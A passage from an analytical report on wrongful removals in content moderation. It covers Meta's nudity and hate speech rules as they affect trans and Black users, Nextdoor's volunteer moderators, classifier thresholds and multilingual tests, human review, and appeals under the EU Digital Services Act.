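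The argument about scale is less persuasive because the existing rule is already complicated. Reviewers have to inspect scars, which takes time, and Meta had already updated the policy more than 13 times in five years. Allowing all bare chests would be simpler, but it would remove the default protection for women. Banning them all would also be simpler, but it would take down millions of holiday photos of bare-chested men.

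Meta can judge consent case by case, but it has offered this to few users. In the 2025 decision, the Oversight Board accepted that two Himba women in Namibia, where going bare-chested is customary, had implicitly consented to a photo because they looked straight at the camera and appeared in other pictures with the person who posted it. Only Meta's specialist teams could make such an exception. Meta kept up two of the four posts in that decision, both from accounts in a programme that provides extra review. One account belonged to a political party and the other to a newspaper.

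Board members disagreed about the underlying rule in the 2023 case. Some wanted a nudity policy that made no distinction by sex or gender. Others liked the principle but doubted that Meta could control non-consensual images without the distinction. A third group thought that human rights law permits distinctions based on reasonable and objective criteria, and that abolishing this one could cause other harms. As Meta noted, the Board did not tell it to "free the nipple". The Board's recommendation left room for all three positions.

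### What people told the Board

The public was also divided. The Board received 130 comments on the case and published 84. Mayworm, Albert and Haimson (2024), in *Misgendered During Moderation*, analysed 83 of these, leaving out one that two of them had written. Two researchers separately coded three comments and compared results, and then one of them coded the rest. The writers of 27 comments were openly trans or represented a trans organisation, and the writers of another 42 implied that they were trans. Five comments were hostile to trans people.

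Commenters overwhelmingly objected that the policy assumed everyone was either male or female. Several added that removing a non-binary person's photo as "female" nudity amounted to telling them they were a woman. One asked how Meta could know anyone's gender unless they stated it in their profile, since pronouns alone don't establish it.

They disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted neutral wording, such as "developed breast tissue" in place of "female breasts". Others wanted the same rule for all chests, and others wanted clearer definitions and examples. New wording may change very little. One person who supported it conceded that the photos hidden behind a warning would still mostly show "female-presenting nipples". Mayworm and colleagues therefore want Meta to re-examine its classifiers and how it trains reviewers, and to consult trans policy experts before it writes rules instead of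 after a dispute.

The comments are good evidence of how the rule confuses people, but they can't show how often it leads to mistakes. People with a grievance had more reason to write, and nobody checked the removals they described. The Board also withheld comments it considered abusive, so the published set probably understates opposition.

### When nobody is naked

Platforms also treat material without nudity as adult. ACON, an Australian HIV organisation, told the Board that Meta had removed its prevention messages as nudity or solicitation, and that it now chose its words to avoid removal rather than to best reach its audience. Another commenter interviewed 12 sexual health organisations, nine of which reported harm from Meta's moderation. In the American survey by Haimson and colleagues, wrongful removal of "adult" content was the kind of removal that most distinguished trans participants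 from others.

An early example came in December 2018, when Tumblr, a blogging site that many trans people used to document their transitions, banned most adult content, including "female-presenting nipples". Its software soon also flagged plainly harmless pictures. Tumblr allowed nudity again in 2022, but not sexually explicit images.

Search filters can also hide posts as sexual content without removing them. In January 2025 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *User Mag* that Instagram had been hiding results for hashtags such as #trans, #gay and #nonbinary from teenagers, under a setting meant for sexually suggestive content. Meta reversed the restriction, called it a mistake and said it did not consider LGBTQ terms sensitive. One possible cause is that pornography sites use some of the same words as labels, so a filter built from adult material could learn to associate them with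 sex. Meta did not confirm this in its statement.

In 2026 the complaints shifted to suspensions of whole accounts. In September, Meta restored the suspended Instagram accounts of several LGBTQ venues, publications and community figures (Wells, 2026, *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions*, *Attitude*). The restorations suggest that at least some of the suspensions were mistakes. But in late November, Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* cited a count by the advocacy group Repro Uncensored of more than fifty LGBTQ accounts suspended in a week, apparently without breaking any rule.

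All Out's *Hey Meta*, a campaign petition, puts the worldwide total in the hundreds and says Meta gave no clear explanations. It too relies on Repro Uncensored's records, so the two figures do not confirm each other. Neither figure comes with a count of other accounts that Instagram wrongly suspended in the same period, which would be needed to show that LGBTQ users fared worse. It is also unclear how many of the suspensions in these figures were for sexual content.

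### How to find out how common these errors are

The published figures on nudity removals don't separate trans users from others. Meta reversed 21% of the Instagram nudity removals that users appealed in April to June 2022. The Oversight Board cites a study by Witt, Suzor and Huggins in which up to 22% of removed images of women's bodies were apparent false positives. Both figures are shares of removals, not false positive rates.

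For *(In)visible moderation* (2022), Thach, Mayworm and colleagues observed r/FTM, a Reddit forum for trans men and others who were recorded as female at birth, and two categories on the livestreaming site Twitch, one of them for broadcasts from pools and hot tubs. Reddit's tools hid removals from ordinary users, though the forum's volunteer moderators often explained their decisions. On Twitch, moderation was visible in the live chat, and some streamers discussed their own bans or heard viewers' appeals on air. That openness makes it easier to hold moderators to account, but it also exposes people to the offensive messages being moderated. Observing moderation can show how people learn why a post disappeared, which removal counts leave out, but it does not produce an error rate. Haimson co-wrote this study, the survey and the analysis of comments, so their agreement is weaker support than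 agreement among three separate teams would be.

An experiment could measure the errors directly. With the subjects' permission, researchers would collect photos of trans men, non-binary people and cisgender men and women, matched for pose, clothing and background. They would run the photos through a platform's classifier and show them to the platform's reviewers, sometimes with a caption stating the person's gender and sometimes without. If the caption changed the reviewers' decisions but not the classifier's, the software would need access to the text. Comparing chest photos taken after cancer surgery with ones taken after top surgery would show whether the system treats similar scars differently.

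Comparing removals of bare-chested photos of cisgender and trans men would take far fewer examples than a study of all posts, because mistakes are probably much more common among these photos. If a platform wrongly removed 5% of cisgender men's permitted photos and 10% of trans men's, a study would need about 430 permitted photos from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People who know the written rules, including trans people, should first sort the photos into permitted, forbidden and gray-area groups without seeing the platform's decisions.

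The experiment would not show how often trans users lose posts in ordinary use. To measure that, Meta would need a voluntary survey about gender, the removal records described earlier, the rule it cited for each removal or suspension, and the number of times someone reviewed the post.

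## Rules that ignore race, and the people who report posts

Meta's hate speech rule treats all races the same, unlike its nudity rule, which treats men's and women's bodies differently. An insult to white people therefore counts as much as an insult to Black people. People who write angrily about racism often write about white people, so they can lose posts even when software and reviewers apply the rule correctly.

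### How an equal rule sorts posts

In *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, an article for the US investigative newsroom ProPublica, Angwin and Grassegger (2017) described training material that Facebook had given its reviewers. One slide had a quiz question about which of three groups the hate speech rule protected (female drivers, Black children or white men), and the correct answer was white men.

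Facebook's reviewers checked two things. Every trait that defined the targeted group had to be on the company's list of protected characteristics, which included race, sex and religion but not age or driving. The post also had to contain a listed type of attack, such as a slur, a curse or a call for violence. "White men" combines race and sex, so it passed the first check. "Black children" combines race with age, so Facebook treated it as a "subset" and gave users more freedom to attack it. A person familiar with the decision told ProPublica that some subsets, such as female drivers, had not seemed especially sensitive, so the company defaulted to free speech.

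Four invented posts show how the 2017 rule worked.

| Invented post | Group it names | Attack? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men are filth. | Race and sex, both protected | Yes | Removed |
| Black teenagers are filth. | Race and age, a subset | Yes | Left up |
| Bikes only started vanishing when *that family* moved in. | None | Not in the text | Left up |
| White men hold most of the power in this town. | Race and sex, both protected | No | Left up |

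A Black user might write the first post after a bad day. A reviewer or a classifier can easily recognise it because it insults a whole group by name. The post about the bikes could do more harm to a Black family on that street, but a reviewer would have to know which family the author meant and what the author was hinting at.

Facebook applied the rule to real posts in the same way. After a terrorist attack in London, the US congressman Clay Higgins called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left his post up because it targeted only a subset of Muslims. Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist, wrote "All white people are racist". Facebook removed her post and disabled her account for seven days.

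### Removals that follow the rule and removals that don't

In 2019 the actor Liam Neeson said that, decades earlier, he had roamed the streets looking for Black men to harm after a friend told him a Black man had raped her. Carolyn Wysinger, a high school teacher and activist, shared a post about the interview and commented that "White men are so fragile" and that a Black person's mere presence challenges them. EFF's *Proving Their Point* reports that, by her account, Facebook deleted the comment within 15 minutes and warned her that she would lose access for 72 hours if she posted it again.

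Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) explains the removal as an application of Facebook's rule, because Wysinger had targeted a group defined by protected characteristics. On that reading, Facebook made no mistake. But "fragile" could be considered a criticism rather than an attack, which would put the post in a gray area.

Other removals are harder to defend under the same rule.

| Author | Post | What Facebook did | How it fits the rule |
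|---|---|---|---|
| Didi Delgado | "All white people are racist" | Removed it and disabled her account | Correct use of a disputed rule |
| Carolyn Wysinger | "White men are so fragile" | Removed it | Correct use, or a gray area |
| Tanya Faison | "Dear white people, it is not my job to educate you" | Removed it | Probably a false positive |
| Leslie Mac | "White folks. When racism happens in public — YOUR SILENCE IS VIOLENCE" | Locked her out, then apologised | False positive |
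| Layla Saad | A passage from a book about how white women treat women of colour | Removed it, then restored it | False positive |

Mac asked white people to speak up. Faison, a Black Lives Matter organiser whose case Díaz and Hecht-Felella describe, declined to teach them. Neither insulted them. Saad's passage was much more critical, but The Daily Beast's *Facebook Apologizes for Banning Paragraph From Black Woman's Book* reports that Facebook called removing it a mistake. Blavity quotes the company as concluding that the post had not broken its standards.

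These cases cannot show what share of such removals were mistakes, because they became known through users' complaints and press coverage. Publicity and personal contacts also helped to reverse some decisions. Facebook restored Mac's account after the news site TechCrunch wrote about it. The activist Shaun King, whose account Facebook suspended in 2016, wrote to people he knew at the company and regained access in about six hours, according to Fortune (2016). At the time, most users could not appeal the removal of a single post.

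### Facebook's plan to rank attacks by harm

Facebook had investigated Black users' complaints since at least 2017. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, describe an internal study called Project Vibe, for which an outside firm interviewed Black users in their homes. According to the study, Black users might leave because of how the company applied its hate speech policy. When a civil rights group raised the same complaint in 2018, company officials said these were one-off mistakes.

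In 2019 researchers on a second project, "worst of the worst" or WoW, asked more than 10,000 Facebook users to rate 75 examples of hate speech to learn which attacks users considered most harmful. Of the ten posts that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people, according to the Washington Post article in the Press Herald. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. White conservatives whom the researchers visited in Southern states largely agreed with the ranking.

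The hate speech that Facebook's software targeted differed from the content that users found most harmful. According to an internal document from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal expressed contempt or disgust for white people and men, or treated them as inferior. But 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful in 2019 attacked four groups: Black people, Muslims, Jews and LGBTQ people. During the George Floyd protests in June 2020, the three derogatory terms that the software removed most were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker".

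The researchers traced this partly to the rule that treated all groups equally, and partly to training that prioritised common, milder insults such as "men are pigs" over rarer, more harmful ones. Facebook had also stopped automatically deleting many slurs because its software could not recognise friendly uses. This protected people who reclaim slurs but also left up slurs used as abuse.

The two percentages show that much of what the software removed was content that users considered less harmful. Neither is an error rate, and every removal could have been correct under the rule.

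In December 2019 the WoW team proposed that software should automatically delete hate speech only when it attacked Black, Jewish, Muslim or LGBTQ people or people of mixed race. The software would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could report everything else. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, and other leaders rejected most of the plan in February 2020. They objected that the plan left out other groups, including women and Mexicans. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" regarded hate towards trans people as an expression of opinion.

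Facebook spokesman Andy Stone later said that under the full plan, Facebook would have automatically removed fewer posts that called women inferior or expressed contempt for multiracial people. His point about women is a serious objection, but the Post lists multiracial people among the five groups the plan would have protected, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about them.

The leaders did accept one change. In October 2020 Facebook told a small group of staff that its software would no longer automatically delete contemptuous comments about "Whites", "men" and "Americans". Such comments still broke the rule, and users could still report them. According to internal documents, the change reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day. Either the 90% figure covered only some automatic hate speech removals, or the change stopped only part of that 90%. Otherwise, automatic hate speech removals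 would have totaled only about 11,000 a day before the change, which seems far too low for a service with roughly two billion users.

After the change, the software missed posts that it would previously have deleted correctly under Facebook's own rule, so each of these became a false negative. It is unknown how many of the 10,000 came from Black users. Díaz and Hecht-Felella point out that Facebook did not change the policy itself or fully explain how it judged the results. The change also could not prevent mistakes unrelated to insults about white people. In November 2020, for example, Instagram cited its hate speech rule when it removed a post that asked followers to "Thank a Black woman for saving our country".

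### Equal protection or unequal harm

A rule that treats all groups equally is easier to predict and apply. When Dave Willner joined Facebook's content team in 2008, its rulebook was one page long and ended by telling reviewers to remove anything else that made them uncomfortable. He later oversaw a 15,000-word version. Under an equal rule, reviewers do not have to decide which groups have suffered most. This matters on an international service because the same post can circulate in India, where Muslims are a minority, and in Pakistan, where they are the majority. Monika Bickert, then Facebook's head of global policy management, defended uniform rules on these grounds while admitting that they "do not always lead to perfect outcomes".

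A list of specially protected groups would also invite lobbying. A government could claim that its country's majority is the real victim and demand protection from a minority's criticism. Equal rules have not kept politics out of moderation either. Donald Trump's posts about banning Muslim immigration broke Facebook's rule against calls for exclusion, but Mark Zuckerberg ordered an exemption.

Supporters of equal rules can add that insults hurt white people too. One of the ten posts rated worst in the WoW survey was a violent comment about white people. In the experiment on partisan disagreement described earlier, participants chose to remove hate speech against white people only slightly less often than hate speech against Black people. They would probably not have supported a rule that ignored attacks on white people.

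Critics answer that applying the same rules to the same words doesn't protect everyone equally from harm. Danielle Citron, a law professor, told ProPublica that Facebook's colour-blind approach would "protect the people who least need it". A Black man who is called a criminal can lose a job or have a neighbour call the police on him, while a white man who reads that white men are fragile usually faces no such risk. The WoW survey supports a difference in severity, but its 75 posts differed in wording as well as in the group they targeted. A better test would change only the name of the group and ask members of each group about the effects.

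*How Hate Frames Target Marginalized Communities and Police Dissent* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) makes a newer version of the criticism, arguing that moderation has unfairly targeted Muslims and other marginalised people while missing credible threats from groups with institutional support. The Center has catalogued more than 1,100 posts on elected officials' accounts that called for Muslims to be deported or stripped of citizenship. If those posts broke a rule against excluding people because of their religion, they stayed up because the rule wasn't enforced, not because it treats all religions equally.

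Weighing history and power requires judgements that many users would dispute. The WoW team left women off its list, although it hoped to add other groups later. A rule would also have to cover cases such as a white trans woman and a Black man who insult each other. If the rule depended on the author's identity as well as the target's, the platform would have to ask about or guess each author's race and gender. WoW avoided that problem by considering only the target's identity.

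A platform can take harm into account without exempting insults to powerful groups. It can apply the same prohibition to everyone and choose which violations its software looks for first, as Facebook did in October 2020. It can also ban particular comparisons because of their history.

### The rules in late 2026

An October 2026 version of Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy still protects every race equally, but its list of harmful stereotypes reflects history. The list includes Blackface, comparisons of Black people to apes or farm equipment, and claims that Jewish people control financial institutions. The policy has also closed part of the gap in the 2017 training slide. It now protects age when a post combines it with another protected characteristic, so it covers Black children.

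Wysinger's comment would still be a difficult case. Meta bans insults about a group's character or mental characteristics, including allegations of cowardice and stupidity, but its list of examples is not exhaustive. One reviewer could group "fragile" with "cowardly", and another could consider it too mild to count.

The section on the most severe attacks exempts statements about less than half of a group, or about people described as having committed violent or sexual crimes. So "Some white men are savages" could stay up, but "White men are savages" could not. The exemption lets people condemn racist killers in strong terms, but it also allows attacks on minorities that target only the supposed criminals among them.

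The shop worker who repeated a customer's remark about Black people would depend on another exception. Meta allows people to share hateful speech to condemn it or report on it, but it may remove the post if their intention is unclear. Her post is at risk because she never said she disagreed with the customer.

Meta's rule protects trans and gay people less than other groups. It bans allegations of mental illness against protected groups but allows them when they are based on gender or sexual orientation. The Oversight Board asked Meta to frame its policies neutrally and remove the word "transgenderism" from this rule. Meta had not done so a year later, according to an article on longform.social, and the word was still there in October 2026.

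YouTube's *Hate speech policy*, as it stood in July 2026, bans content that promotes hatred based on attributes including race, sex, gender and sexual orientation. It does not distinguish between more and less powerful races. In 2025 YouTube removed "gender identity and expression" from the list and deleted an example about calling a protected group mentally ill, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube’s removal of “gender identity” from hate speech rules* (2025). "Gender" might still cover trans people, but users can no longer tell that from the list.

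X's index of rules still covered hateful conduct in March 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. When X was Twitter, the company justified its policy by expressing particular concern for people who had been "historically marginalized", but the policy protected everyone in a listed category equally, as 9to5Mac's *X deadnaming and misgendering policy reinstated* shows. Twitter's *Updating our rules against hateful conduct* (2019) reports that people the company consulted wanted a narrower rule that would leave them free to use dehumanising language about hate groups, political groups and other "non-marginalized groups".

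### Who reports a post

When software stops looking for a kind of insult, removing that insult depends on whether someone reports it. Facebook's 2020 change did this for contempt for white people, and Meta's 2025 changes did it for many other violations. Global Voices' *Prize-Winning Novelist's Facebook ‘Joke About White Guys’ Is Gone* (2016) said that Facebook removals usually started with a user's report. The novelist's joke came back within a day.

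A rule that applies equally to every race can still produce unequal removals if people report some groups' posts more than others'. Suppose Black and white users each write 1,000 posts that break the rule by insulting another race. Other users report 300 of the Black users' posts and 100 of the white users', and reviewers correctly remove them all. Black users lose three times as many posts, although the false positive rate is zero for both groups. The inequality would show up only in the false negatives, since 900 of the white users' rule-breaking posts stay up, compared with 700 of the Black users'.

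In organised mass reporting, people agree to report the same post or account to try to get it removed. The number of reports should not matter, because it does not change whether a post is harmful. But each extra review is another chance for a wrongful removal, as with the trans couple's photos on Instagram. A platform can limit that risk by combining all the reports into a single review.

The evidence that groups organise to report Black users' posts is mostly testimony. Tamela J. Gordon, who ran a closed Facebook group for about 115 Black women, told Dwoskin and colleagues that its members were "constantly getting reported" for posts inside and outside the group. Outsiders cannot see posts in a closed group, so flags on those posts must have come from a member or from software. Users rarely learn whether a person or software flagged a post, so they may blame organised reporting for a classifier's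 decision, or the reverse. A platform could look for bursts of reports from connected accounts, then have reviewers who know nothing about the reports judge the posts.

Fear of being flagged also changes how people write. Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page with 10,000 members, learned to type "wipipo" instead of "white people". Gordon's group avoided "white" and "Black" with a capital B, and eventually also avoided "men are trash".

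### Reviewers who see only part of a post

Platforms contract out much of their review work, and the contractors' staff have to decide within seconds. In 2017 Facebook was expanding its review workforce from 4,500 to 7,500 people. Bickert said the company audited every reviewer's work weekly to check that they applied the rules consistently. Such audits can catch reviewers who misapply a rule, but not bias in the rule itself or in which posts are sent for review.

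Facebook's civil rights auditors found in 2019 that the company was removing too many posts in which people spoke out about discrimination. Reviewers had no specific training in hate speech, and Facebook did not let them see comments, accompanying photos or profile pictures, in order to protect users' privacy. Facebook was testing specialised hate speech teams by the end of 2020.

Reviewers who work quickly and lack context can more easily mistake someone who reports abuse for the abuser. In 2017 Facebook suspended the writer Ijeoma Oluo after she posted screenshots of threats and racist comments she had received. It also removed a post by Stacey Patton, a journalism professor, who asked why white vigilantes who kill unarmed Black people are not treated as criminals, while Black people who kill each other are called "animals". Facebook never told her why, and ProPublica found no apparent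 violation. A hurried reviewer could have noticed "Black people" and "animals" and missed that Patton was objecting to the comparison.

### Nextdoor's volunteers

On Nextdoor, unpaid neighbours called leads vote on whether reported posts stay up. In spring 2020, days after the company declared that Black lives matter, users across the United States found that leads were deleting posts that said the same.

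Viviene Huston, a restaurant server in Atlanta, asked her neighbours on Nextdoor to learn why people were protesting. Her post disappeared within an hour, and a lead told her that it was about national politics, asked for donations and used Nextdoor as a "soapbox". Huston told BuzzFeed News that protests were happening in her own city and that neighbours had been asking for weeks for donations to people affected by Covid-19. Nextdoor restored the post the same day, and dozens of neighbours thanked her for it.

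In NPR's *It's 'Our Fault'*, Nextdoor's chief executive, Sarah Friar, said the deletions were "really our fault". She explained that leads had followed an outdated rule against national topics and that the company had been too slow to tell them Black Lives Matter was a local topic. By that account, many leads had applied a written rule correctly, and such removals became false positives only when Nextdoor changed the rule.

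Her explanation fits Huston's case better than Dylan Hailey's. Hailey, a security engineer in California, commented "#BlackLivesMatter" under a neighbour's post, and Nextdoor's notice cited a rule that users should be helpful and not hurtful. The hashtag didn't attack anyone, so its removal looks like a false positive under the old rules too. Leads in his area also removed at least one comment sympathetic to the police, which suggests that some wanted to end the whole argument, not just silence one side.

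Nextdoor rewrote the guideline to allow conversations about racial inequality, promised training in unconscious bias and began recruiting Black moderators. In February 2021 it said its own trained staff handled all reports of racism. That could protect a post that a neighbour had reported as racist, but probably not one reported as uncivil. Nextdoor's earlier rule had ignored the subject of race, but in March 2021 the company banned "All Lives Matter" when people use it to undermine racial equality or the Black Lives Matter movement.

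The results mostly measure approval and participation. According to Nextdoor, 90% of members who viewed the clarified guidelines on local and national topics rated them positively. By July 2022, more than 35,000 moderators had registered for its course on inclusive moderation and over 10,000 had finished it. Nextdoor had hundreds of thousands of moderators in 2020, so if that number had not fallen, no more than about one in twenty had completed the course. More than 95% of participants said they would act if they encountered racial profiling, coded language or criticism of someone's tone, but that measures intentions, not decisions about real posts.

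Nextdoor also reports a 75% fall in racial profiling and a 30% fall in uncivil content. Both come from changes to the posting process made before 2020, and neither measures wrongful removals. Lee and colleagues' experiment with reworded guidelines is better evidence that new wording can change what people flag. Since May 2022, Nextdoor has told users which guideline a hidden post broke and let them appeal. In April 2023, it gave US members the option to state their race and gender. It could use those answers to compare wrongful removals between groups, but its updates up to December 2023 include no such figures.

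## What reduces wrongful removals, and the cost in missed abuse

A platform can reduce wrongful removals by getting better at telling harmless posts from harmful ones, which can also reduce missed abuse. It can instead demand stronger evidence before removing a post, but it will then miss more abuse, because some abusive posts will fall short of the stricter standard too. Many remedies do some of each, so a fall in wrongful removals is hard to interpret without a count of the abuse that stayed up.

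### Raising the threshold

The earlier example of two invented dialects shows how raising the removal threshold reduces wrongful removals but misses more abuse. Harmless posts scored 0.30 on average in the first dialect and 0.40 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Suppose harmful posts in both dialects score 0.85 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.70 is 1.5 standard deviations below that average, so the system catches 93% of harmful posts. A threshold of 0.80 is half a standard deviation below it, so the system catches 69%.

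| Threshold | False positive rate, first dialect | False positive rate, second dialect | Harmful posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.38% | 2.28% | 93% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% | 0.38% | 69% |

Both groups lose fewer harmless posts at the higher threshold, although the ratio between their false positive rates rises from about six to about nine. If each dialect has 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them harmful, raising the threshold prevents about 1,870 wrongful removals in the second dialect and 340 in the first. It also lets through about 240 more harmful posts in each. The platform prevents nearly eight wrongful removals for every additional harmful post it misses in the second dialect, but fewer than two in the first.

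One argument for group-specific thresholds is that they can equalize false positive rates. With a threshold of 0.70 for the first dialect and 0.80 for the second, both groups would have a false positive rate of 0.38%. But the system would catch only 69% of harmful posts in the second dialect, compared with 93% in the first.

This increase in missed abuse disappears if the second dialect raises the scores of harmful posts as much as those of harmless ones. Harmful posts would then have an average score of 0.95, and a threshold of 0.80 would still catch 93% of them. Sap and colleagues' results give this assumption some support, since one of their classifiers missed far fewer offensive tweets in African American English than in white-aligned English.

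A single threshold can also produce different error rates across languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier whose typical score for harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the hateful French sentences and 25% of the Portuguese ones. Separate thresholds could even out these differences, but they wouldn't make the classifier better at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. It did this little better than chance in both languages.

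Platforms would also have to identify the dialect of every post, using software that can misclassify "Smh" as African American English. People who wanted to post abuse could imitate the dialect with the more lenient threshold.

### Better classifiers, tested for both errors

Engineers can try to correct a classifier's scores by giving labellers more context, or by adding harmless examples of the words and dialects it misjudges, and then retraining it. In the experiments described earlier, labellers who knew a tweet's dialect were less likely to say it could offend someone, and adding harmless passages to Jigsaw's training data made false positive rates more even across identity terms.

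Neither result shows whether missed abuse rose or fell. A labeller who learns to make allowances for a dialect may also excuse a real threat written in it. Sabadin and colleagues therefore want developers to check how a fix for wrongful flags in one community affects that community's protection from abuse, and how a fix for missed abuse affects wrongful flags, before considering either fix finished. Making a system more sensitive in a language it handles badly would catch more abuse, but it would also remove more legitimate posts by that language's speakers.

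They tested five openly available systems on published test sentences in eleven languages. The harmless sentences resembled hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful claim to reject it or using a swear word in a friendly way. The hateful ones, about 140 per language, contained no slurs, swear words or explicit insults. Each table cell gives the share of harmless sentences a system flagged, then the share of hateful sentences it missed.

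| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% / 61% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% / 15% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% / 9% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

Counting only false positives can be misleading. The keyword list flagged no harmless Hindi sentences because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the test sentences, so it could not detect Hindi abuse either.

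In English, the larger version of Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds than the smaller one, so a better model can reduce wrongful flags without letting more abuse through. But the larger size helped little in Arabic or Hindi. AUC, the chance that a hateful sentence scores higher than a harmless one, rose from an average of 0.65 to 0.81 in the other nine languages, but in Arabic and Hindi it was still below 0.60, close to the 0.50 that guessing would give.

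The researchers compared each system with individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. The system did reliably worse than the speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful.

The results support the argument that both errors need measuring, but they are weaker evidence that both fall on the same people. The only clear case was PolyGuard, which flagged harmless sentences most often in Arabic and missed more hate there than in any other language except Hindi. The test did not include African American English, so applying the conclusion to Black Americans is an inference. It also used sentences written by experts, and the three guard models were built to check chatbot requests.

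Repeating such a test for Black or trans users requires enough cases, because chance alone produces gaps between groups. If a system had a 10% error rate for each of ten groups and researchers tested 100 cases per group, the highest and lowest measured error rates would still differ by about nine percentage points on average. According to Sabadin and colleagues, detecting an error rate ten points higher in one group takes about 200 cases per group, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 800.

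Changing a model's instructions takes fewer resources than retraining it, but the results vary. Explaining quotation to GPT-4 greatly reduced its wrongful flags, while defining reclaimed slurs for ShieldGemma mostly made it more lenient. Reworded guidelines also reduced wrongful flags by human users.

### Putting people between the score and the removal

A classifier that makes too many mistakes to delete posts by itself can still rank them for human reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that a classifier scored highest. In a batch of 100,000 tweets with 290 hateful ones, the top 3,200 would include about 145 hateful tweets and 3,055 harmless ones. Deleting all 3,200 automatically would be indefensible, but reviewers could check them and keep the harmless ones.

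The researchers simulated this arrangement, giving priority to tweets that also attracted a lot of engagement in their first ten minutes. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the arrangement cut users' exposure to hate by an average of 24.5% across six languages. Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese speakers got almost no protection.

Preventing 80% of the exposure to hate in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, assuming a wage of $20 an hour. Doing so in all eight languages in the study would have cost 7.9%. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that so much hate stays online because of how platforms spend their money rather than technical limits.

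Their main measure was exposure to hate, which doesn't count wrongful removals, and more review can increase those. If reviewers wrongly removed 5% of the 3,055 harmless tweets, that would be about 153 tweets, slightly more than the roughly 145 hateful tweets they reviewed. If reviewers' mistakes were independent, requiring two of three to agree would reduce wrongful removals to about 22. It would also catch about 97% of hateful tweets if each reviewer recognised 90% of them.

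Having several people review a post works only if they make different mistakes. Three reviewers who all follow Meta's "default to female" instruction may all misjudge the same photo of a trans man, in which case the platform has paid for two extra reviews without correcting the error.

Meta says it also reduces reviewers' workload by using language models to take posts out of the review queue when there is high confidence that they break no rule. A mistake at that stage leaves abuse online but does not remove a harmless post.

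### Hiding or rewriting instead of removing

Some platforms hide offensive posts from part of the audience. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 Nextdoor users, in which filtering changed how visible offensive content was but not how users behaved. A filter can therefore protect readers, but people may go on writing as before. A harmless post hidden by mistake stays online, but its author may not know that fewer people can see it, which is the usual complaint about shadowbans.

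Another proposal is to rewrite posts instead of removing them. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, first measured how removal changes what people discuss. They used a language model to place 5 million US political tweets in a mathematical space where tweets with similar meanings are close together. They then deleted the most toxic tweets from this set and measured how much that changed its average position and spread.

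Deleting every tweet with a Perspective score above 0.8 changed the collection about as much as deleting four of its 67 topics at random. Deleting the same number of random tweets had no such effect. The change was almost the same after the researchers adjusted for toxic language, which suggests that some topics lose more posts because people discuss them more harshly. When a language model rephrased the toxic tweets instead, toxicity fell and the range of topics changed much less.

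Rewriting a post about racism could remove what its author wanted to report. A polite version of the shop worker's post might say that a customer "made an unfair generalisation", and her friends would no longer know what she had heard. A model might also turn African American English into standard English. Offering the new wording as a suggestion that the author could refuse would avoid the worst of these problems, but it would leave more abuse unchanged.

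### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Appeals correct individual mistakes. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must tell the user which rule it applied, what facts it relied on and whether it used automation. The user can complain to the platform for free, and can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but the platform does not have to follow its decision. By February 2026, platforms had reversed about 50 million, or 30%, of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, disagreed with 45% of the hate speech removals it examined.

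Appeals let little extra abuse through, because a post usually stays down until someone has looked at it again. But a post about a protest happening that day may be restored too late to be useful, and appeals help only people who use them.

In the invented example with three groups, group A lost 98 harmless posts and group B lost 196. Suppose users appeal half of these removals in group A and a quarter in group B, and every appeal succeeds. The platform then restores 49 posts in each group. That leaves 49 wrongful removals in group A and 147 in group B, so the ratio between the groups grows from two to three, even though restoring equal numbers looks fair.

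Some groups probably find appeals harder to use. For *Disparate Content Moderation*, Appelman (2023) interviewed about ten organisations in Europe, including Transgender Europe. They described platforms that did not explain their decisions or respond to complaints, and procedures that people could not find or understand. Success often depended on having a contact inside the company. People with reason to distrust the law, such as sex workers, were also wary of formal procedures.

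The interviews took place in spring 2023, before the Act's appeal rules applied to the largest platforms, so some of these barriers may no longer exist. Appelman also acknowledges that the sample included no anti-racist organisations.

The Act could also help researchers find out whether errors differ between groups. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from the largest platforms to study certain risks in the EU. They could ask for removed posts, classifier scores and the results of appeals. But a platform cannot provide data on users' race or gender identity if it never collected it.

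The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights. Sabadin and colleagues want regulators to require these assessments to report performance by language. The Act does not explicitly recognise that moderation affects groups differently, and Appelman suggests using the assessments to do so.

### Moderation run by the community

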